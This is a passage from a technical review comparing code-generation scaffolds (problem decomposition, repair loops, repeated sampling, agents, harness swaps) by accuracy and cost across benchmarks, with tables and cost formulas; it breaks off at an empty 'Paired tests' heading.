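Wolf and colleagues assume that text about the other part adds random noise to the scores a model gives possible next tokens, and that this noise is as likely to help the correct token as to hurt it. Suppose the correct token has a 90% chance. If the noise lowers its score by two relative to the alternatives, its chance falls to 55%, while the opposite noise raises it only to 99%. Noise can therefore lower the chance of an already likely token much more than it can raise it, and over hundreds of tokens the losses multiply.

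To test this, they joined pairs of unrelated problems from HumanEval or CodeContests into single tasks and sampled 200 solutions to each task with Llama 3 8B. Most HumanEval pairs took about twice as many attempts to solve in one call as the formula N_1 × N_2 predicts, and some took ten times as many. Most CodeContests pairs took at least five times as many as predicted, and some took 20 times as many. Llama 3 70B did much better on the same pairs, but when a task combined four problems, it usually needed more than five to ten times as many attempts as predicted.

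These results support a penalty for mixing tasks, but they don't support the prediction of how it grows with length. When Wolf and colleagues measured the probability of the benchmarks' reference solutions, the penalty grew by a factor of about 2.7 for every 20 tokens. At that rate it would reach a factor of about 22,000 over 200 tokens, far above the 20 or less they found by sampling. They also paired unrelated problems, whereas the parts of one program usually provide useful information about each other. And they gave the model a correct split, which a real scaffold has to find.

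Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, give evidence on both sides with their benchmark suite EvoEval. In one test, they chained pairs of HumanEval problems so that the output of the first became the input of the second. When GPT-4 had solved both problems separately, it solved the chain only 75% of the time, which fits the findings of Wolf and colleagues.

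In another test, Xia and colleagues used GPT-4 to split 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller problems each, and checked the splits by hand. Each model wrote one program for each whole problem and one for each part, at temperature 0.

| Model | Solved whole | Solved whole and in both parts | Solved only in parts | Solved in parts, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47 | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39 | 29 | 4 | 33 |
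| Claude 3 | 39 | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| Gemini | 19 | 13 | 10 | 23 |

When problems were split into two parts, GPT-4 failed one part of ten problems that it solved whole, and it solved no problems that it failed whole. Gemini, the weakest model in the table, solved four more problems in parts than whole. This is the pattern to expect if splitting helps mainly with problems that a model can't yet solve in one call.

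Xia and colleagues suggest that models partly reproduce solutions they saw in training. HumanEval was already widely available online, while the split versions were new, so the models may have had an unfair advantage on the whole problems. A part can also fail its own tests on an input that the complete program would never pass to it. The models are from 2023 and 2024. The test allowed only one attempt per part, so it doesn't measure the benefit of recombination.

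### DecompRL at different budgets and difficulties

Decugis and colleagues compared DecompRL with whole-program generation on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, allowing each method the same number of generated tokens. The table gives coverage for Qwen 2.5 7B without further training, with standard reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning that rewards success in any of eight attempts, and with DecompRL.

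| Tokens per problem | Untrained | Standard training | Training for eight attempts | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 29% | 27% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 46% | 48% |

DecompRL uses about 4,000 tokens to split a problem once and write the functions, while a whole program takes about 550. A limit of 5,000 tokens therefore allows only one split. DecompRL catches up with whole-program generation at around 50,000 tokens and then leads by two or three percentage points, or six to eight of the 279 problems.

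The budgets are equal only in generated tokens. At 500,000 tokens, the model trained for eight attempts writes nearly 900 programs. DecompRL writes about 125 splits and may run up to 4,096 combinations of each, for a total of as many as 512,000 programs. Because the figures measure coverage, running more programs also gives DecompRL more chances to pass a weak hidden test by luck. A usable scaffold would still need a selector.

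DecompRL solved up to 35% of LiveCodeBench's hard problems at high token budgets, but on the easy problems it did worse than the untrained Qwen model writing whole programs. Decugis and colleagues attribute the weaker results on easy problems to a "format tax", a loss of accuracy when the model has to write in an unfamiliar form. Only 65% of the solutions in the CodeContests training set contain functions, so models may have seen little code organised this way.

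Splitting problems lowers scores most when the model has not been trained to do it. Before DecompRL training, the Qwen model scored 14.0% with about 4,000 tokens when it wrote whole programs and 11.0% when it split problems. Training raised the score with splitting to 18.0%. For Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, training raised the score with splitting from 11.9% to 27.8%, but the comparison does not include a score for whole programs. On the 117 CodeContests validation problems, splitting lowered the coverage of Llama 3.1 8B from 26.6% to 14.5% at the same token budget. A scaffold that only prompts an ordinary model to split problems could therefore easily lower its score.

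Training also reduced the number of functions in each split over time. Eventually this would leave a single function, which is the same as writing the whole program. Yet with 100 splits per problem, models that used more functions improved faster than those that used fewer. Decugis and colleagues recommend using DecompRL to find solutions to hard problems, which can then serve as training data. They don't recommend it as a replacement for ordinary training when a model is already strong. They didn't test any leading reasoning model.

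### Gains from planning and evolving whole programs

*SEMAG* reports larger gains, but its comparison with a single call isn't at equal cost. With GPT-4o, SEMAG raised the pass rate on 140 LiveCodeBench problems from 46.4% to 65.0%, and on the easy ones from 80.0% to 86.7%. A single call already produced a program that passed the public tests on 65 of the 140 problems, but 55 problems reached the debate stage, so SEMAG cost much more than the baseline on those.

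On 139 APPS problems, SEMAG scored 89.4% on introductory problems, 80.4% on interview problems and 32.6% on competition problems. LPW, a rival scaffold that checks a plan step by step before coding, scored 87.2%, 65.2% and 34.8%. The percentages fit a set of 46 competition problems, so LPW solved only one more of them than SEMAG. Both scaffolds did much better on these problems than a single call, which scored 13%. SEMAG's lead over LPW on interview problems is more convincing than its lead over a single call, because SEMAG used 5% to 19% fewer tokens than LPW on the benchmarks compared.

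GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before answering. SEMAG also ran with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 on CodeContests, where it scored between 48.7% and 52.6%. Those runs have no single-call baseline, so we can't tell from them whether the gain holds with better models.

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) used newer models. Its scaffold, also called BACE, keeps a set of about 10 to 15 whole programs and a set of generated tests. Over ten rounds, it alternates between asking the model to repair, rewrite or merge programs and asking it to write tests that some programs pass and others fail. Because a test may itself be wrong, BACE treats a pass as uncertain evidence and uses it to update the estimated probability that each program and each test is correct. If a program fails a public test, its probability drops to zero. Like SEMAG, BACE doesn't split the program into parts.

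They tested it on 80 LiveCodeBench problems published after March 2025 (18 easy, 25 medium and 37 hard). The pass rates are averages over three runs. MapCoder and CodeSIM are earlier scaffolds that rely on planning and on reasoning about the public examples.

| Model and scaffold | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, single call | 96.3% | 76.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MapCoder | 46.3% | 38.7% | 18.0% |
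| GPT-OSS-120B, CodeSIM | 90.7% | 82.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BACE | 100% | 86.7% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini, single call | 83.3% | 48.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, MapCoder | 85.2% | 68.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, CodeSIM | 92.6% | 77.3% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, BACE | 96.3% | 78.7% | 44.1% |

BACE raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by about four points on easy problems, 11 on medium ones and 24 on hard ones. It helped GPT-5 Mini most on medium problems. MapCoder halved GPT-OSS-120B's score on easy problems, mainly because the model often failed to follow the required output format. MapCoder improved GPT-5 Mini's scores at every difficulty level, so a scaffold's effect on one model may not carry over to another.

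The single calls used far less computation than BACE. Silva and Perera partly separated the effects of BACE's components on the 37 hard problems, using GPT-OSS-120B. A program from the initial population that passed the public tests was correct 29.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for a single call. Using generated tests as well to select the program raised this to 33.3%. Repeatedly revising the programs, guided only by the public tests, gave 41.4%, and the full method gave 49.6%. The versions with revision also made many more calls than the initial sampling, so part of their advantage may come from the extra calls.

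Both models can reason before answering, but Silva and Perera set the reasoning effort to "minimal" for GPT-5 Mini and "low" for GPT-OSS-120B. Higher effort nearly doubled GPT-OSS-120B's score on SWE-rebench, and it lets a model do much of these scaffolds' planning and correction within one call. The 24-point gain on hard problems was measured with most of the model's reasoning turned off, so it could be much smaller at higher effort.

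## Cost, and what comparisons at equal cost show

Part of BACE's lead over single calls may come from the extra compute it uses. Comparing methods at an equal budget per problem removes this ambiguity, but the winner can depend on which resource the budget limits.

### Units of cost

Model providers charge different prices for input tokens, which make up the request, and output tokens, which the model generates and which usually include its reasoning. If a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge much less for those tokens, called cached input. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports that under one Alibaba Cloud plan, an output token costs four times as much as an uncached input token, and a cached token costs a tenth as much as an uncached one.

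Suppose a problem statement takes 1,000 tokens and each program takes 2,000. One scaffold makes ten independent calls. Another runs a repair loop of ten calls, and each call includes the statement and all the earlier programs. The table compares them, using the Alibaba weights to convert everything into uncached input tokens.

| Unit | Ten independent calls | Ten-call repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 10 | 10 |
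| Output tokens | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Input and output tokens | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Weighted tokens without caching | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Weighted tokens with caching | 81,900 | 107,100 |
| Elapsed time | about 1 call | 10 calls |

The loop uses the same number of output tokens as the independent calls but four times as many total tokens, and it costs 31% more with caching. A budget in total tokens therefore favours independent calls, while a budget in output tokens doesn't count the loop's rereading. Comparing by elapsed time favours best-of-N because its calls can run at once. Counting model calls tends to disadvantage agents, since a short call that lists the files in a directory counts as much as a long one that writes a program.

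Rereading earlier text affects cost most in agents, because they resend their growing history with every call. If each step adds the same amount of text, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) identifies input tokens as the main cost of coding agents. But sending less text can raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text returned by an agent's tools raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

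Published token counts sometimes leave out reasoning tokens. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 121,000 tokens on HumanEval with up to four repairs per problem. Including reasoning tokens would raise that total to about 489,000, and would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 162,000 to about 994,000.

Dollars at list price combine all kinds of tokens into one figure, but prices change and differ between providers. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that dollars are the right unit for choosing a system to use but the wrong one for research on models, where a result shouldn't change because a provider cuts its prices. The paper also warns buyers against substitutes for price. For example, Mistral compared costs by number of active parameters, which made its Mixtral 8x7B model look about as cheap as Llama 2 13B,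 but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral as for the Llama model.

Of these units, only elapsed time includes running the candidate programs. In one of the DecompRL experiments, running the programs took several times as long as generating them.

### Spending by difficulty band

A scaffold that stops at its first success spends much less on easy problems than on hard ones. If it makes at most ten attempts, the expected number is

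(1 − (1 − p)^10) / p

The table applies this, at $0.10 per attempt, to the three bands from the sampling example, where single attempts succeed 80%, 20% and 1% of the time.

| Band | Expected attempts | Spending per problem | Problems solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.25 | $0.13 | 100% | $0.13 |
| Medium | 4.5 | $0.45 | 89% | $0.50 |
| Hard | 9.6 | $0.96 | 10% | $10.00 |

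With equal numbers of problems in each band, the hard problems account for 63% of the cost and 5% of the successes. Making all ten attempts on every problem would cost $1.00 per problem, so stopping early roughly halves the total cost, but it saves almost nothing on hard problems.

*FC-SWE* (2026) shows the same effect in agent runs on 500 software tasks. The base model needed up to five attempts per task to solve at least half the tasks, using an average of 8.22 million tokens per task. With up to ten attempts, it solved at least 60% and used an average of 13.57 million. The second five attempts added only 5.35 million tokens because solved tasks were not retried. A version trained to recover from failed attempts reached 60% with four attempts and 5.08 million tokens. These token counts are approximate because part of each total is estimated from text length and a few logs are missing.

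A scaffold can stop at the first success only if it has a way to recognise success. The *FC-SWE* totals leave out attempts after the first success, which assumes a perfect checker. If the checker in the three-band example accepts 5% of wrong programs, average spending on a hard problem falls from $0.96 to $0.77, because wrong programs end some searches early. The scaffold solves 8% of the hard problems and submits a wrong program for another 38%. Cost per solved task is still $10.00, so this measure does not show that the submissions have become unreliable.

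### Two ways to combine price and success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure the expected cost of one correct answer. Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. After the first attempt, the scaffold has spent c and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again. Its expected total spending E therefore satisfies E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives

E = c / p

The expected cost of a correct answer is infinite for a problem that the model never solves. Erol and colleagues handle such problems by including a human expert, at an estimated hourly rate, among the available methods. They then measure how much each model or technique lowers the cost of the cheapest method. In their tests on arithmetic, knowledge and mathematics questions, having a model refine its own answers or taking a majority vote rarely saved enough to justify the extra calls. They used models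 released up to early 2025 and didn't test code.

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, start from a fixed budget instead. A budget of C dollars pays for C/c attempts, and the chance that they all fail is

(1 − p)^(C/c) = exp(−C · (−ln(1 − p) / c))

The method with the largest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

therefore has the smallest chance of failure. This quantity is the log failure likelihood per dollar, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. Dong and Shigida also prove that if the budget is large compared with the price of an attempt, mixing several methods on one problem is no better than spending everything on the best one. Each dollar spent on a method lowers the logarithm of the failure chance by a fixed amount, so the method with the largest reduction per dollar should get all the money.

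The two measures can rank the same pair of scaffolds differently:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 90% | 30% |
| Price per attempt | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| Expected cost per success, c/p | $0.56 | $0.50 |
| Log failure likelihood per dollar, −ln(1 − p)/c | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Chance of success within $1.50 | 99.9% | 97.2% |

Scaffold B is cheaper for someone who keeps trying until the problem is solved, because it often succeeds after one or two cheap attempts. Scaffold A is better for someone who can spend $1.50 on each problem and wants as few failures as possible. With that budget, three attempts with A all fail 0.1% of the time, while ten with B all fail 2.8% of the time. The expected cost includes the savings from stopping early, while the log measure depends only on whether the whole budget is enough.

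When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the measures agree on hard problems but can disagree on easy ones. The log measure also assumes that budgets divide into whole attempts. A budget of $0.30 doesn't cover one attempt with scaffold A, but it covers two with B, which then succeeds 51% of the time.

Both formulas apply to a single problem. At $0.10 an attempt, the three bands' average success rate of 34% gives a cost of about $0.30 per success. But the average of the three bands' separate costs is $3.54, because the hard band costs $10.00 per success. A benchmark's overall score and average price are therefore not enough to calculate the cost of solving a typical problem. A mixture of methods can also be justified when problems differ in kind, since one scaffold may solve problems that another never does.

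### Charts of cost and accuracy

Plotting accuracy against cost removes the need to combine them into one measure. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is both cheaper and more accurate. Users can also combine two systems by randomly splitting problems between them. If one solves 60% of problems for $0.10 each and another solves 80% for $0.50 each, an even split solves 70% for $0.30 each, on average. A third system that solves 68% for $0.35 each is therefore a poor choice, although neither of the first two is both cheaper and more accurate.

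Kapoor and colleagues used such a chart in 2024 to compare published coding agents with three simple scaffolds on HumanEval. The *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful* gives the settings:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times at temperature 0, relying on the small variations that remain there.
- Warming also makes up to five calls but raises the temperature, from 0 on the first call to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two.
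- Escalation starts with the small Llama-3 8B model and moves to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4 if the programs keep failing.

All three stop when a program passes the example tests in the problem description and submit that program for scoring on the full tests. The published agents were LDB, which debugs failed programs; Reflexion, which has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again; and LATS, which searches a tree of alternative solutions.

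Over five runs of each system, the best agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Escalation was more accurate than LDB with GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. With GPT-3.5, LATS took more than two hours on some problems and had not finished one of them after five hours. Tests with older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave similar results.

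This comparison used a real stopping rule, so the simple scaffolds lost points when their selector chose a wrong answer. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the published gains don't show whether planning, reflection and debugging help, since the papers hadn't compared them with plain retries. But HumanEval is easy, and they accept that the techniques may be more useful on harder tasks like those in SWE-bench.

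Charts like this also leave out the cost of designing a scaffold. On HotPotQA, a benchmark of factual questions, Kapoor and colleagues paid once for an automatic search for shorter prompts, which cut the running cost with GPT-3.5 by 53% at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions. A scaffold that needs a lot of tuning can therefore be worth the expense for a company with millions of requests but not for someone with a few hundred.

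### Repeated calls against an agent

For contest problems, the most direct equal-budget test comes from Dong and Shigida. They took 216 Codeforces problems from Divisions 1, 2 and 3, where Division 1 is for the strongest contestants, and used only problems published after the release of the models they tested. They compared three ways to spend up to $2 on each problem:

- Repeated calls ask for a complete C++ solution each time, with no memory of earlier attempts.
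- One run of SWE-agent can write files, compile and run programs, and revise its solution until the money runs out.
- Three independent SWE-agent runs get a third of the money each.

A separate comparison capped each problem at 50 model calls instead of $2. At every level of spending, repeated calls to OpenAI's o3 and two other models solved more problems than either kind of agent run. They led in all three divisions and also per model call. The gap was widest on small budgets and narrowed only slightly on larger ones. SWE-agent used prompt caching, so paying full price to reread text doesn't explain its higher cost.

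Dong and Shigida looked more closely at one easy Division 3 problem, which Claude Sonnet 4 solved in just under 30% of single calls. The agent's cost rose almost with the square of its number of calls, and its chance of success approached 100% more slowly per dollar than it did with repeated single calls. A much harder Division 1 problem showed a similar pattern, though with more uncertainty. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the agents' failed runs, the most common weakness it found was an algorithm that was too slow. In other runs, the agents kept making small changes to the same wrong idea or worked on side issues.

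An agent run that costs as much as m single calls is worth its price only if its success rate is at least the coverage of m calls, which their formula gives. For a run that costs as much as ten calls, the required rate is nearly 100% in the easy band, 89% in the medium band and 10% in the hard band. Agents are therefore most likely to be worth their price on problems that single calls rarely solve, although in this experiment they weren't worth it even in Division 1.

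The Codeforces judge checked the result of every repeated call, and a problem counted as solved if any submission passed, so repeated calls had the benefit of a perfect selector. The agent had access to the same judge. Its instructions were to submit as soon as it had a candidate, use the verdict if the submission failed, and keep going until one passed. The rules therefore didn't favour repeated calls, but the design probably did, because every repeated call produced a submission, while the agent used many of its calls to edit and run code. The agent was also told that it didn't need to test a program before submitting it, which made its ability to run its own tests less valuable.

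The result therefore shows how cheaply each method finds a correct program when a judge will check unlimited submissions. If only one submission counted, repeated calls would need a selector, and their lead could shrink or disappear, whereas the agent could test its program before submitting it. Dong and Shigida used only one agent framework and note that a more specialised one might do better.

### Repairing a program or starting again

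Repair loops involve a similar choice, since after each failure the next model call could write a new program instead of fixing the old one. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made the first careful comparison of the two options. Its scaffold samples several initial programs and runs them on the tests. For each failure, the model explains the error and writes a corrected version. The paper compares this scaffold with sampling the same total number of programs independently, on HumanEval and on 300 APPS problems.

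In relative terms, with GPT-4 on APPS, generating ten initial programs and one repair of each solved 5% more problems than generating 20 independent programs, while generating two initial programs and ten repairs of each solved 3% fewer than generating 22 independent programs. Repair worked best when the scaffold started with many different programs, since one of them was then more likely to be nearly right. GPT-3.5 gained very little from repair on APPS overall. Comparisons by number of tokens, which also count the explanations, showed the same general pattern.

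The table shows how often a repaired program passed the tests at each APPS level.

| Model that writes the repair | Source of the explanation | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Code Llama | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 29.1% | 11.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 28.8% | 8.7% | 8.6% |

Both repairs and new attempts succeeded less often on harder problems. Compared with generating independent programs, repair helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more as problems got harder. GPT-3.5 solved up to 34% more competition problems with repair, but this is a relative gain on a very low pass rate, measured on only 60 problems. Code Llama gained less from repair on harder problems.

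Better explanations of what was wrong with a program helped both models repair it. GPT-4's explanations roughly doubled GPT-3.5's repair rate. In a smaller test with 40 failed GPT-4 programs, explanations from human programmers raised GPT-4's repair rate from 33.3% to 52.6% overall, and from 3.7% to 14.7% on competition problems. Of GPT-4's own explanations, 32 of 80 were clearly wrong, compared with 7 of 80 human ones. Finding the mistake was therefore a major obstacle for the models of 2023.

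Arimbur's more recent results favour repair over independent sampling. Four models attempted HumanEval problems either with one initial program and up to four repairs or with five independent programs.

| Model | Repair: pass rate | Repair: tokens | Independent: pass rate | Independent: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
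| Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than independent sampling and becomes more competitive as models get stronger. The conclusion about tokens depends on the stopping rule. Repair stopped at the first success, while the totals for independent sampling appear to include all five programs for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, that total is 231,000 tokens over 820 programs, or about 280 tokens each. If independent sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed roughly 250 programs and 70,000 tokens, well below the 112,000 that repair used.

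The pass rates are also close. Llama 3.3 70B's lead with repair is four problems, and its first-attempt score varied by three percentage points between runs at temperature 0. The repair runs used temperature 0 and the independent runs used 0.8, so the comparison varies temperature as well as method. Arimbur also tried repair on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, where it raised the scores of all four models tested, but did not compare it with independent attempts there.

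In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) controlled for these differences. Three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder attempted the MBPP+ tasks, with up to eight retries if the first program failed. All retries used temperature 0.8 and stopped at the first success. They differed only in what was added to the original prompt: nothing, the failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the failed program with the test output, or the failed program and test output with an instruction to explain the failure first.

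| Model size (parameters) | First attempt | New attempts | Failed program shown | Test output added | Explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Repair with test output raised the smallest model's score 12.2 points above that of a single attempt, but left it 6.1 points below that of new attempts. Adding the test output to the notice that the program was wrong made no measurable difference. New attempts also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. The explanations gave the 7-billion-parameter model its highest score, but they used 2.5 times as many output tokens as new attempts, and the lead over new attempts was not significant.

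Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, in which a model shown its failed program tends to write nearly the same one again. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the prompt included it, compared with 2% to 14% when it didn't. Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause, because lengthening the prompt with solutions to other tasks had no clear effect. The harm was smaller for models with better first attempts. Across six configurations from two model families, showing the failed program lowered the score by 13.8 points when the first-attempt score was 20%, and by 1.9 points when it was 71%.

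This helps to reconcile Verma's results with Arimbur's. A strong model's failed program is often nearly right, so it is reasonable to spend the next call editing it. A weak model's program more often follows the wrong approach, which a new attempt is more likely to avoid than an edit. The kind of error also matters. In Arimbur's experiments on HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors, where the error message identifies the fault, but only about 45% of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer.

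Guidance can still beat new attempts when it supplies something the model lacks. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tests retries for programs that control an agent such as a robot. Within five retries, short guidance recovered 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3% for new attempts, and used fewer tokens. A fixed template for the task and guidance meant for a different type of failure both worked about as well, so the gain seems to have come from general advice about the task rather than a correct diagnosis.

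### One long run or ten shorter ones

In software tasks, unlike short contest problems, an agent has to read and run existing code before it can make a useful change. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how best to divide a token budget on such tasks. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all with the same simple tool-using scaffold. The coding tasks were 100 problems from SWE-Bench Pro and 86 from TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line work.

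They estimated how often at least one of several runs would succeed if the runs shared a fixed total budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget was 30 million tokens, which allowed either one run of up to 30 million or ten runs of up to three million each. The table gives averages over the six models and the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs do better from |
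|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |

At equal cost, ten runs on SWE-Bench Pro solved about three more tasks out of 100 than one long run, but only when each of the ten had at least 2.3 million tokens. With fewer tokens, one long run did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools, ten runs began to outperform one long run at only about 22,000 tokens per run.

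The budgets were upper limits, and on SWE-Bench Pro a single run rarely reached them. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the models received no feedback on their submissions, 92% of runs ended this way and 8% used all their tokens. When they learned whether each submission was correct, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit. Raising a run's limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. The comparison therefore equalizes the token limit but not the number of tokens used, and some of the benefit of ten runs may come from using tokens that a single run would leave unused.

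The budget's unit also affects the result. The budget counted every token equally, including text that the model reread repeatedly during a long run. Providers charge less for cached text, so a dollar budget would probably penalize long runs less.

On all five benchmarks in this part of the study, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. The trend was strong on TerminalBench and weak on SWE-Bench Pro, but with six models even a strong trend is tentative. On TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models get more out of a single long run, so restarting helps them less.

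As in the Codeforces experiment, any correct submission counted, and each run could make up to 999 submissions. Between the first submission and the last, the share of solved tasks rose by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on TerminalBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. A user without the hidden tests would have to choose among the final answers of ten runs, and an imperfect choice could easily cancel a gain of three points.

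### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much work an attempt needs before it has any chance of success. Suppose that an agent has to spend two million tokens reading a codebase, and that each further million gives it a 20% chance of finishing the task. Half of all runs, however, settle on a wrong approach at the start and never recover. The chance that at least one run succeeds is then:

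| Total budget (tokens) | One run | Two runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 42% | 43% | 0% |
| 20 million | 49% | 66% | 0% |
| 30 million | 50% | 72% | 65% |

At 20 million tokens, each of the ten runs uses its whole share on reading. At 30 million, ten runs do better than one because some of them avoid the wrong approach. This resembles the late crossover on SWE-Bench Pro. If a better model takes the wrong approach in only a tenth of its runs, one run of 30 million tokens succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 86% for ten shorter runs. This would explain why newer models gain less from restarts. Splitting the same budget into two runs would raise the success rate to 98%, so the best division of a budget can lie between the extremes an experiment tests.

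A contest problem requires almost no reading because the whole statement fits in one short prompt. Each call can produce a complete program, and if one call takes a wrong approach, a new call can try a different one at little cost. Repeated calls therefore did well on Codeforces, even with a strong reasoning model such as o3.

The repair experiments fit the same explanation. Repair keeps the work already done, along with any mistake in the approach, while a new attempt discards both. On short exercises there is little work to save, so repair is worthwhile only if the failed program is close to correct, which is more likely with a strong model. In a large codebase, an agent that starts again has to repeat all its reading, which favours continuing, at least until the agent starts to repeat itself.

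Changing how answers are checked can reverse these results. Except for the HumanEval comparison by Kapoor and colleagues, the coding experiments at equal budgets counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the scoring tests. This favors independent attempts, which would otherwise need a selector to choose among them. If the selector is as weak as CodeT was on APPS competition problems, a method that produces 50 varied programs could have much higher coverage per dollar and still score lower than one that produces a single carefully tested program.

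## The same model in different coding agents

Switching from one complete coding agent, such as Claude Code, to another changes many scaffold settings at once, whereas adding samples changes one. The switch can raise or lower the score.

### What a swap changes

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared Claude Code with two open-source agents, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. All three allowed up to 300 model calls per task but differed in most other respects.

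| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | command line, file reading and editing | command line, file reading, editing and search | command line only |
| Instructions and tool descriptions sent with every call | 16,600 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 800 tokens |
| History grows too long | shortens it automatically | shortens it automatically | run ends |
| A reply reaches the length limit | asks the model to continue | does not ask it to continue | did not happen |

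mini-SWE-agent also cuts the middle out of any command output longer than 10,000 characters. If the only useful error message in a test log is there, the model has to run another command to find it.

Extra samples can't lower coverage, but switching agents can make some tasks easier and others harder because it changes the text the model receives. A change in the total score isn't enough to identify which of the many differences between the agents caused it.

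### Swaps and reruns

Liu and Han ran seven models in all three agents on SWE-bench Verified. Their hard set was the 45 tasks estimated to take over an hour. Four of the models attempted a larger set of 447 of the remaining tasks, 445 of which could be scored. As a control for swapping agents, Liu and Han also reran the same model and agent on the same tasks, with nothing changed, to measure how much scores vary by chance.

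The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each run solved.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 11, 11 | 15, 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19, 20 | 17, 14 | 17, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 19 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 18, 18 | 20, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 21, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 27, 27 | 21, 20 |
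| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 | 37 |

Each agent scored highest with two models, and two agents tied for first with the seventh. The largest gap between two agents' average scores across all the models was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. With HY4-Preview, the five-task gap between mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode disappeared in the second run.

At the median, two runs of the same model in the same agent had different outcomes on 13% of the hard tasks. The figure was also 13% for the same model in different agents, so changing the agent changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. Two different models in the same agent had different outcomes on 26% of the tasks.

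Agents can differ in quality even when their rates of disagreement are equal. If six of 45 outcomes change, the score moves by 13 points when all six go the same way and not at all when three go each way. Liu and Han therefore checked whether an agent kept winning the same tasks. With the two Qwen models, two agents disagreed about a task in both runs in 12 cases. The same agent won both times in five of these cases and the winner changed in seven, about what chance would give.

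### Paired tests

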